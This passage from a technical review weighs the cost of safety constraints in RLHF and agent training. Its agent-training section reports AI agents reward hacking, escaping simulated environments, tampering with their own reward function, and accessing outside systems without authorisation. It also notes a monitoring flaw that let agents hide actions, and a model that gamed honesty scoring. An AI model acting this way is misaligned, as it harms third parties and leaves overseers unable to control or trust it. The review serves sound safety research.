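An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model discourages strange text that happens to score well.

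### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

People asked which of two answers is better overall have to decide how much harm a helpful answer may do. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so two careful people can disagree about which is better. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Before ranking, the crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime.

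The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% of the time about safety, compared with 61.7% when other crowdworkers gave a single overall preference. Asking about the two separately made the labels more consistent, but they were still noisy.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model needs something extra, because rankings only determine differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the rankings the same, but it would change which answers fall below a cost limit. Dai and colleagues therefore also use the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model $C$ minimises

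$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(y_w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(y_l)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the more harmful answer higher. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the border between them. Roughly speaking, $\sigma(C)$ is the probability that a crowdworker would call the answer harmful, which is 50% at a score of 0 and about 5% at −3.

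Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the ranking term can outweigh the labels. In their example, one safe answer has a score of −0.9, and a second safe answer repeatedly ranks as slightly more harmful. They calculate that with about five answers per prompt, the second answer's score ends up at +0.1, on the harmful side. But they count each label once per answer, while the loss above counts it once per comparison. Under that loss, the two terms balance at a score of −0.45, which is still on the safe side. The trained cost model can still score safe answers as harmful, but this example doesn't show that the loss forces it to.

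### From every answer to an average

Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\bigl[R(y)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\bigl[C(y)\bigr]+d\le 0$$

The cost threshold is $-d$, where $d$ is a safety margin. The threshold was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

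As in the robot experiments, a limit on the average cost still permits some violations. The model can also offset harmful answers by making safe ones safer. Lowering one answer's cost from −4 to −8 reduces its estimated chance of being harmful only from 1.8% to 0.03%, but it lets another answer's cost rise from −1 to +3, where the estimated chance is 95%, without changing the average.

Training follows the same pattern as PPO-Lagrangian in the robot experiments. The algorithm updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from a moving average of cost:

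$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

$J_C$ is the average cost plus the margin, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\lambda_k=1$, $\alpha=0.04$ and an average cost two units over the threshold, the multiplier rises to about 1.08. Updating its logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. The algorithm divides the combined training signal by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier shifts weight from reward to cost without making the updates larger.

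### Three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they collected answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data.

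On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also did better in direct comparisons, which Dai and colleagues summarise as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Based on human judgements, it scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

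The fall in harmful answers is strong evidence that the method made this model safer on these prompts. People judged the finished model, so the result doesn't depend on the cost model's scores. Retraining the cost model in each round also helped it stay accurate as the answers changed.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with subtracting a fixed multiple of cost from the reward, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier can reach the same optimum, so Safe RLHF's advantage probably came from training or from the choice of weights. Its adjustable multiplier may have reached a weight that the experiment didn't include, or adjusting the multiplier during training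 may have produced an easier sequence of updates.

### Why two gains do not show a zero price

Alpaca-7B became both safer and more helpful, but it had no previous RLHF, so training it on human preferences would probably have made it more helpful with or without a cost limit. The gain therefore does not rule out that the cost limit made the model less helpful than it would otherwise have been.

The final model's helpfulness score is 1,364, on a scale where Alpaca-7B scores 1,000. The results don't show whether safety training lowered that score, because that depends on what training on reward alone would have produced with the same amount of data and computing power. If it would also have produced 1,364, safety training did not reduce helpfulness. If it would have produced 1,500, safety training lowered the score by 136 points, and people would prefer the reward-only model's answers about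 69% of the time.

Dai and colleagues did not train a model on reward alone. The closest substitute is the run that gave cost a weight of only 0.01. They say this run improved on one goal at the expense of the other, which suggests that the trade-off is real, but they do not use it to calculate the price of safety. They also trained a model on single overall preferences, and it became considerably more helpful but gained much less harmlessness than Safe RLHF. That isn't a reward-only model either, because people already take harm into account when they give an overall preference.

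A proper comparison would start both models from Alpaca-7B and give them the same number of labels, rounds and training steps. Researchers tailor new prompts to the latest model's weaknesses, and a reward-only model would have different weaknesses. They would therefore have to decide whether to give both models the same fixed prompts or tailor new prompts to each model separately, and this choice could change the measured price of safety.

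The comparison would also need ordinary prompts. Dai and colleagues drew their evaluation prompts from harm categories, public datasets and attacks on earlier models. Because their crowdworkers ranked helpfulness independently of harm, a good plan for becoming a serial killer counts as helpful. A loss of helpfulness measured on such prompts therefore includes help that no developer wants to provide. The loss that matters to most users is on legitimate requests, including those that only sound dangerous.

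### Trade-off curves from 2025 and 2026

Later methods change the constraint, the training algorithm or both. Pandit and colleagues train the cost model only on labels of harmful and safe, so its score is a probability between 0 and 1. They then replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\bigl\{J_C(\pi)-d,\,0\bigr\}$$

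The best solution provably exceeds the threshold $d$ by at most $\varepsilon$ if the penalty $\lambda$ is at least the maximum reward divided by $\varepsilon$. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, a penalty of 100 would be enough to keep the overshoot to at most 0.1. "Certifiable" refers to this bound, which covers the average learned cost of an ideal solution but not the cost of any single answer.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without using a reward model. The method first trains a model on the helpfulness comparisons, then uses it as the source of reward information while training another model on the harm comparisons. One version adjusts the multiplier to meet a limit.

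*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. In its simplest form, LARA generates several answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ and $c$ are the learned reward and cost. To choose $\lambda$, the researchers generate 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts in advance. Increasing $\lambda$ never raises the average cost of the ideal policy, so a simple search finds the smallest value that meets the cost limit. The paper also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that requires high confidence that a model meets its limit, because an average measured on a limited number of answers can be low by luck.

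LARA provides the fairest comparison of the four methods. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives a reward-only system with the same model and the same number of answers to choose from. Chittepu and colleagues also report the multiplier at a series of limits for a model with three billion parameters. Because the multiplier is the slope of the trade-off curve, the price at a limit $\tau$ is the area under the multiplier:

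$$\text{price}(\tau)=\int_{\tau}^{\tau_0}\lambda^*(t)\,dt$$

where $\tau_0$ is a limit loose enough not to bind. Their multiplier is 0 at a limit of −3, 0.07 at −3.5, 0.27 at −3.75, 0.61 at −4, 1.66 at −4.25 and 17.4 at −4.5. Since it never falls as the limit tightens, these values give a lower and an upper bound on the price. The price is in points of learned reward, less a penalty for departing from the original model.

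The table uses these bounds for LARA. For Du and colleagues' method, it shows the helpfulness lost relative to the method's loosest setting, which had an average cost of 5.6. Scores from different studies are not on the same scale.

| Method | Parameters | Safety level | Helpfulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | 7 billion | 2.45% of answers harmful | not measured |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF (Pandit and colleagues) | 7 billion | 106 of 120 attack prompts answered safely | not measured |
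| Primal-dual DPO (Du and colleagues) | 7 billion | average cost 4.5 | 5.9 points |
| | | average cost 3.0 | 11.6 points |
| | | average cost −2.5 | 14.0 points |
| LARA (Chittepu and colleagues) | 3 billion | cost limit −4.00 | 0.08 to 0.25 points |
| | | cost limit −4.25 | 0.23 to 0.67 points |
| | | cost limit −4.50 | 0.65 to 5.0 points |

At a limit of −4, LARA's loss is small, at 0.25 points. If the whole loss were in helpfulness, people would prefer the unconstrained answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for equally helpful answers. The loss then rises steeply as the limit tightens, and at −5 no multiplier works, because the model doesn't generate enough answers that are safe by that standard. A retrained model could generate safer answers, so this failure is partly due to the method. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better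 than LARA did. Three methods that steered the model one token at a time made it less helpful.

These limits have no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the harm labels that give zero its meaning in Safe RLHF. They set the limit at −4 for a Llama model and at 0.8 for a Qwen model of the same size, because the Llama model's costs were already low. The price of safety measured at a limit of −4 therefore can't be translated into a share of harmful answers without labelling the answers.

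Du and colleagues' results do not show the best available trade-off between helpfulness and cost. As the constraint tightened, each unit of cost removed lowered helpfulness by 5.4 points, then 3.8, then 0.4. The best possible curve is concave, so along it the loss per unit would never shrink. Using the loosest model for 68% of prompts and the strictest for the rest would give an average cost of 3.0 and a helpfulness score of −2.8. The model trained for that average cost scored −10.0. At least 7.2 of the 11.6 points it lost were therefore due to training, not the constraint.

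The runs were also very sensitive to the training limit. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.495 reduced the average cost by 1.5, measured with a different cost model from the one used in training. Each run lasted only 20 steps and started from a model that had already gone through constrained training. In another test, which used scoring models with the same names, a version with a fixed multiplier of 3 reached an average cost of −10.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.1, making it much safer than all four models on the curve and more helpful than three of them.

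Du and colleagues include a model trained on harm alone in their comparison, but not the model trained on helpfulness alone that the first stage of the method produces. Scoring that model would take little extra work and would show how much helpfulness each constrained model loses. For a completely fair comparison, it would need as many training steps as the constrained models.

Even without a reward-only model, Pandit and colleagues' results show how training can affect how much helpfulness is lost for safety. Human judges compared Pandit and colleagues' model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half, Pandit and colleagues' model won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. If those judgements are right, Safe RLHF lost some helpfulness unnecessarily. However, Pandit and colleagues wrote the test prompts and labelled the extra training data, so their model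 had an advantage on what they counted as harm.

The strength of the penalty also mattered. When the penalty multiplier varied between 3 and 10, many answers to attack prompts stayed above the cost limit. A fixed penalty of 30 brought every answer below the limit, but the reward model gave many of the answers low scores, including safe ones that could have been useful.

### Over-optimising a learned cost

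If a cost model penalises the word "poison" but not a polite description of the same act, the language model can lower its cost score by wording the act politely. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps improving after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz and others, 2023) examines overoptimization of rewards that combine several learned scores. Past a certain point, higher scores went with worse evaluation results, and the location of that point depended on how the scores were correlated. The paper uses Lagrange multipliers to keep each score within the range where it is still a useful guide. These constraints protect against optimizing a score beyond that range, while Safe RLHF's constraint relies on the score being accurate.

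If that score misses some harm, the slope of the trade-off curve gives a minimum for how much the measured price is too low. Suppose that a model's true average cost is higher than its learned cost by $g$. To bring the true cost down to the intended limit, the developer has to tighten the learned limit by $g$. Because the trade-off curve is concave, this loses at least

$$\lambda^*\,g$$

in additional reward. With LARA's multiplier of 0.61 at a limit of −4, an error of 0.25 would add at least 0.15 points to a price of at most 0.25. The real price would be at least 60% higher than the measured one. The increase would be larger still if the language model found new errors at the stricter limit.

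Pandit and colleagues' data allow a rough check for over-optimisation. Experts reviewed the answers that the team's own model and Safe RLHF gave to 1,000 prompts. The new cost model passed 898 answers from the team's model, 56 of which the experts found harmful, and 786 from Safe RLHF, 72 of which they found harmful. If all the answers it rejected were harmful, the cost model missed 56 of 158 harmful answers (35%) from the model trained against it and 72 of 286 (25%) from Safe RLHF. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because some rejected answers were probably harmless and the two models gave different kinds of answers.

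The same caution applies to the figure of 106 safe answers to 120 attack prompts, because it also comes from the cost model used in training. By that measure, Safe RLHF answered only 22 safely. Over-optimisation alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but human labels would give a better estimate of its size.

Pandit and colleagues also checked whether the two cost models were too strict. They used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's answers and 0.32 on Pandit and colleagues' answers, while human judgements scored 0.89 and 0.92. It also flagged the reply "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it." A language model trained with a cost model that makes such errors may avoid useful warnings as well as harmful advice.

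These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dai and colleagues, whose combined cost model from three rounds predicted 85.8% of safety labels correctly. But the prompts are different, and a cost model can be accurate on answers similar to its training data and inaccurate on others. Pandit and colleagues were testing a competitor's model, so an independent test would be useful.

The reward model also has errors, which can push the measured price in the opposite direction. Training on reward alone most strongly encourages a model to exploit these errors, so that model's helpfulness score may be inflated more than a constrained model's. Using a better measure for only one side of the comparison would therefore give a misleading price.

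### Judges that merge helpfulness and harmlessness

A separate judge avoids scoring a model with its own training signal, but the judge must distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate both from 1 to 10, and when they increased the multiplier, its ratings hardly changed. Across all methods and settings, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models they used as an alternative.

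They conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two into a general impression of quality, and recommend using the learned models to measure the trade-off. Du and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4, whose ratings showed no clear trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They suspect that GPT-4 rates safer answers as more helpful when the question is sensitive. If so, its ratings would understate any loss of helpfulness that comes with safer answers.

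Alternatively, a refusal may be the more helpful answer for some users, and a better-trained model may be both safer and more helpful. Nearly independent scores also aren't necessarily accurate. The learned judges come from the same research programme as Safe RLHF and were trained to score safety and helpfulness separately, so their scores may show a trade-off that users would hardly notice. Separate human ratings at several multiplier settings would help decide between these explanations.

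### From answers to actions

All the models in the table have three or seven billion parameters and were trained from much weaker base models than those used for frontier agents. Chittepu and colleagues repeated one test on a model with eight billion parameters and found that the calibrated multiplier still met its limit. This supports the calibration, but one larger model with a different cost scale can't show how the price of safety changes with model size.

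The models also write one answer at a time. Safe RLHF assigns the reward and the cost at the last token of each answer, then starts afresh with the next prompt. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work. An agent can cause harm through a combination of steps that look harmless separately, such as reading a customer list, compressing it and uploading the file. A cost model that scores each message separately could miss the leak.

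People who label answers also judge what the text might lead to, since the text itself takes no action. Pandit and colleagues count an answer as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user intends. An agent held to that definition would be much less useful for testing a company's security, because the job includes explaining how to break in.

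## Safety costs during training of agents built on pretrained models

When a language model in training writes a harmful answer, a reward model scores the text and usually nothing else happens. An agent in training runs commands, so it can do damage before its developers have a finished policy to test. The simulated robots in Safety Gym broke their safety rules many times while learning. A frontier agent starts training with far more knowledge than those robots had, and it usually trains in a closed computing environment, so its violations during training might matter little.

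### Reasons to expect little cost

Pretrained models already contain information about many hazards that an untrained robot would discover by hitting them. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses this knowledge to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. A pretrained vision-language model scores scenes against a safety rubric, so nobody has to label unsafe moments by hand. These scores are used to train a critic that estimates where the robot can still operate safely. Training increases reward inside that region and teaches the robot to recover when it nears the edge. Across five benchmarks, the safety cost was 57% lower on average than with an earlier method, SafeVLA, and the task success rate was 0.13 higher. Both methods start from pretrained models, so the comparison shows that pretrained knowledge of hazards is usable but doesn't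 measure how many violations it prevents.

Training can also keep an agent close to its starting point, with the same kind of penalty that RLHF uses. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r(\tau)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\tau$ is a whole run, $r(\tau)$ its reward, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the environment responds to each action in a fixed way, the best policy is

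$$\pi^*(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model would take an unsafe shortcut once in a million runs, and the shortcut earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained agent takes the shortcut about once in 135,000 runs. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so in about 2% of runs, and with $\beta=0.05$, in nearly all of them. The penalty therefore prevents rare bad behaviour from becoming common only if it is strong relative to the reward for that behaviour.

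A strong penalty also discourages good discoveries, because the formula penalises clever legitimate methods in the same way as shortcuts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a worked example on controlling drone networks. A policy that only imitates recorded behaviour is very safe but cannot improve on that behaviour, and methods that stay close to the recorded data improve cautiously.

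Isolation is probably the strongest reason to expect low safety costs during training. A coding agent can train on a disposable copy of a computer, and if it deletes the database, the developer throws the copy away. Eckel and colleagues built something similar into the easiest level of their disc task, where the forbidden zone is solid, so an agent that runs into it incurs a cost of 1 but stays where it was.

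Physical robots don't have this protection. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) says their unsafe exploration has qualitatively different consequences from generating text. Partly because of this risk, researchers have mostly tested reinforcement learning for such robots in simulation, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids real collisions during training by training the robot inside a video model that predicts what its camera would show. A small added component predicts the probability of contact at each step.

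### Robots with and without a head start

To measure how pretraining affects safety during later training, an experimenter would train the same agent with and without a pretrained model and count the violations in each case. Few robot experiments come close to this design, and their results conflict.

Outside knowledge can clearly help. In a small grid world in *Parenting* (2019), an agent using ordinary reinforcement learning died thousands of times before it found the best policy. An agent that could ask a person for guidance died once or not at all. It died about 47 times when people gave no guidance but still stated preferences about its behaviour. None of these agents was pretrained, so the experiment measures the value of a teacher who is present throughout, which is more help than a pretrained model gets.

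*Reinforced Imitation* (2018) tested a pretrained start. A robot learning to navigate without a map first imitated demonstrations and then trained with CPO, the constrained algorithm used in Safety Gym. It matched the final performance of a robot trained from scratch in less than a fifth of the iterations. If both robots had collided equally often per iteration, the pretrained one would have had less than a fifth of the collisions. When the only reward was for reaching the target, the robot trained from scratch with CPO mostly learned to avoid collisions and seldom arrived. Ten demonstrations were enough for the robot to reach its target in the vast majority of cases. This supports the idea that an agent that starts out competent doesn't need to avoid its task to stay safe.

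In other experiments, starting from a pretrained policy did not help. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), CPO and a Lagrangian method exceeded the limit early in training when they started from scratch. Starting them from a safe pretrained policy did not make them safer and may have made them worse. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained policy with standard constrained methods often performed poorly and sometimes failed completely.

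*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) offers one explanation. A pretrained policy chooses nearly the same actions every time, so it explores too little to adapt when the cost threshold changes. The Lagrange multiplier may add to the problem. If it starts near zero, as it did for Ji and colleagues' robots, the first updates optimize mainly for reward and can undo the pretrained policy's caution.

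The methods that did reduce violations kept some of the earlier knowledge outside the policy they were training. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), which fine-tunes robots that handle objects, the robot chooses its action by the rule

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } \hat C_H\le\varepsilon\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{if } \hat C_H>\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat C_H$ is the predicted cost of letting the task policy act, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest cost the designers allow. If the predicted cost exceeds $\varepsilon$, a separate recovery policy takes over. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) similarly uses a critic from an earlier task to screen actions while the robot learns a new task.

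Someone still has to supply the knowledge of what goes wrong. In *Recovery RL* (2020), that knowledge comes from recorded violations, which people can stage or supervise before the robot starts learning. This method replaces many uncontrolled accidents with fewer controlled ones. It works for hazards people can foresee and stage, but would be harder to apply to the rule "do not exceed your authority".

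Reinforcement learning changes the same weights that store a frontier agent's knowledge of hazards. The agent is therefore more like the robots that were fine-tuned directly than those with a separate recovery policy, unless its developer adds a monitor that can intervene.

### A language agent before and after training

Experimenters can't run the from-scratch comparison on a language agent, because a model with random weights would produce meaningless commands and never finish a task. They can instead compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

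Anthropic trained one of its larger models on 80 real training environments that were open to reward hacking. It then tested the model in simulated security incidents in which another language model simulated every tool. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. It also tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

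This is good evidence that starting from a pretrained model doesn't guarantee that an agent stays safe however much reinforcement learning follows. But Anthropic picked the environments because they were hackable, so the experiment shows only what badly flawed training can do. Its post includes no violation counts for the two versions. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour substantially reduced reward hacking, so the effect is not inevitable.

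Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI found a similar trend in one of its own training runs, where agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment as the run went on. This is the opposite of the robots that broke the rules most at the beginning, before they had learned anything. A pretrained agent may behave well at first and get worse as training rewards it for finding ways around obstacles. A check early in training would then miss the problem, and so would an average over the whole run if most of it was safe.

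### Persistence and leaks

On a long task, the reward often depends on finishing. An agent that stops at a blocked path gets no reward, while one that keeps looking for another way sometimes succeeds. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens the habit of looking for workarounds, including forbidden ones if the grader doesn't distinguish them from permitted ones. Unsolvable tasks make this worse, because cheating is the only way to get the reward. Anthropic found that environments that were impossible to solve without cheating, or merely vulnerable to it, contributed disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

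Long runs also leave more time for something to go wrong. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes how a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities for unwanted actions because it was persistent. If the chance of a violation were 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance of at least one violation would be about 1% over 100 steps, 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000.

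This matters mainly because isolation can fail, as it did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI then shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September, one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

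These incidents don't give a violation rate for training. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents happened in evaluations, where the model acts but its weights don't change. Anthropic had also switched off its models' usual security safeguards to measure what they could do. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, so the incidents there were not failures of isolation. OpenAI reported that its models had reduced safeguards in external evaluations and that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use.

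Training could still have caused the behaviour seen in the evaluations. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of this behaviour, and Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its incidents. If so, even an agent trained in a perfectly sealed environment can learn a habit that does harm elsewhere.

The number of runs also matters. If a developer runs an agent 10 million times, the agent tries something forbidden in 1% of runs, and one in 100,000 of those attempts reaches an outside system, the developer should expect one real incident. Nearly all the violations are harmless, as expected from the argument from isolation, but that one could be very serious. The fraction that reaches outside systems could also rise as agents improve, because better agents may be better at getting out.

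### What the developers gave up

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI describes the delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a model then close to release. The September pause lasted 11 days, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The table lists the main interruptions at both companies.

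| Developer | What stopped | How long | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental runs | Not stated | Still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred |
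| Anthropic | Changes to its production training environments | About a month from April | Over |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Most training running again by 31 August, some environments still paused |

Anthropic's April freeze came before the summer's incidents. Its staff were producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty set-up. In February, it had discarded three days of training on one model after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding many disclaimers to score well on honesty.

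OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes an ongoing amount of computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored agents use. If the total supply is fixed, about 17% of the computing power the agents could otherwise use goes to the monitors. Over 12 weeks, the agents lose about two weeks of work, as much as they would lose in OpenAI's summer pause. This estimate assumes that the work consists entirely of running agents, although training also involves updating the model, and OpenAI notes that the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

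Investigations also cost money. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the July attack. They had no access to OpenAI's accounts, and their estimate excludes staff time and delayed research.

### Violations per step and weeks of delay

Ray and colleagues measure cost rate in violations per step. Developers report durations in weeks, flagged environments and numbers of incidents, which nobody can convert to violations per step. Anthropic's August post mentions three incidents but not the number of runs they came from. Three incidents would be far more alarming in 10,000 runs than in 10 million.

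The two measures also differ in that a cost rate counts violations that happened, while a pause is training time a developer gives up to prevent more. In the terms used for robots, the cost rate is a point on the cost axis and the pause is closer to lost reward. But a two-week pause may set a developer back by less than two weeks. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs during its summer restrictions, and Anthropic's staff used the April freeze to test and repair environments, which may have made later training more productive.

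A simulator also records every violation, whereas a developer sees only the violations its monitors catch. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times, they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

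Unlike robot experimenters, developers also risk over-optimisation when they train an agent against its monitor, as with a learned cost model. A developer who trains carelessly on a signal loses more when that signal is good at catching violations. Anthropic modified the monitor in its training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

To put a number on the developers' price, a laboratory could train two copies of the same pretrained model on the same tasks. One copy would have the monitoring, network limits and filtered environments, and the other would not. Every tool would have to be simulated, as in Anthropic's experiment, so that the unrestricted copy could not harm anyone. The laboratory would then record:

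- the computing power and the days that each copy needs to reach the same score on new tasks, including the power that the monitors use
- the score that each copy reaches with equal computing power
- violations per 1,000 runs at several points in training, based on a sample that people check independently of the monitors, with attempts to reach outside systems counted separately.

Suppose the unrestricted copy reaches the target score in 20 days with 40 violations per 10,000 runs, and the restricted one takes 24 days with 5. The restriction then adds four days, or 20%, to training time and reduces violations by 35 per 10,000 runs. Repeating this with stricter and looser restrictions would give a trade-off curve for training.

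Simulated tools could distort the violation counts. Anthropic's models were initially told that their environments were simulated, and they may have kept believing this even when they found evidence that the internet was real. An agent may break more rules if it thinks nothing is real, or fewer if it suspects a test. The laboratory could check for this by varying what it tells the agent about its environment.

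For the pauses, a developer would need to publish how much computing power sat idle, how much it moved to other work, and when the delayed model would otherwise have reached the same score. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have most of these records already, but they would have to estimate the date from earlier runs.

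## How the price changes with model size

The most direct way to test whether the performance lost to safety grows or shrinks with capability is to measure it in models of several sizes trained in the same way. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Size is only a rough stand-in for capability, but bigger models from the same family usually do better on most tests.

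### A cost for small models, a gain for large ones

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) first tested a very mild intervention, which was to prompt models with up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful, honest and harmless, without changing their weights. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size.

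*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern with RLHF, which does change the weights. Small models got worse at a wide variety of language tests, a loss the paper calls severe. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better at zero-shot tests, which gave them only the question, and did as well as before on few-shot tests, which also included worked examples.

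Worked examples show a model what sort of answer to give. If the large models' advantage disappears when examples are present, RLHF probably taught them to recognise what sort of answer a question needs and added little knowledge. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved the programming of models already trained on code, and they suggest much the same explanation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper from a month earlier, reported results that fit this pattern less well. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models of three sizes to imitate answers written by people, then trained them further with PPO. In one version, it mixed pretraining text into the PPO stage so that the models would forget less. The table gives zero-shot scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short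 text, and DROP, which asks questions about a paragraph that need counting or arithmetic.

| Test | Training | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | GPT-3, untrained | 54.9 | 67.3 | 78.1 |
| | PPO | 50.7 | 64.6 | 74.3 |
| | PPO with pretraining text | 55.2 | 69.0 | 80.7 |
| DROP | GPT-3, untrained | 17.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| | PPO | 14.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| | PPO with pretraining text | 14.7 | 10.6 | 15.2 |

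On HellaSwag, the loss from plain PPO shows no trend with model size, and adding the pretraining text turns it into a gain at all three sizes. On DROP, the loss from plain PPO grows from 3.0 points to 7.6 and then 14.5 as the model gets larger, or 17%, 38% and 52% of the untrained model's score. Adding the pretraining text barely reduces these losses.

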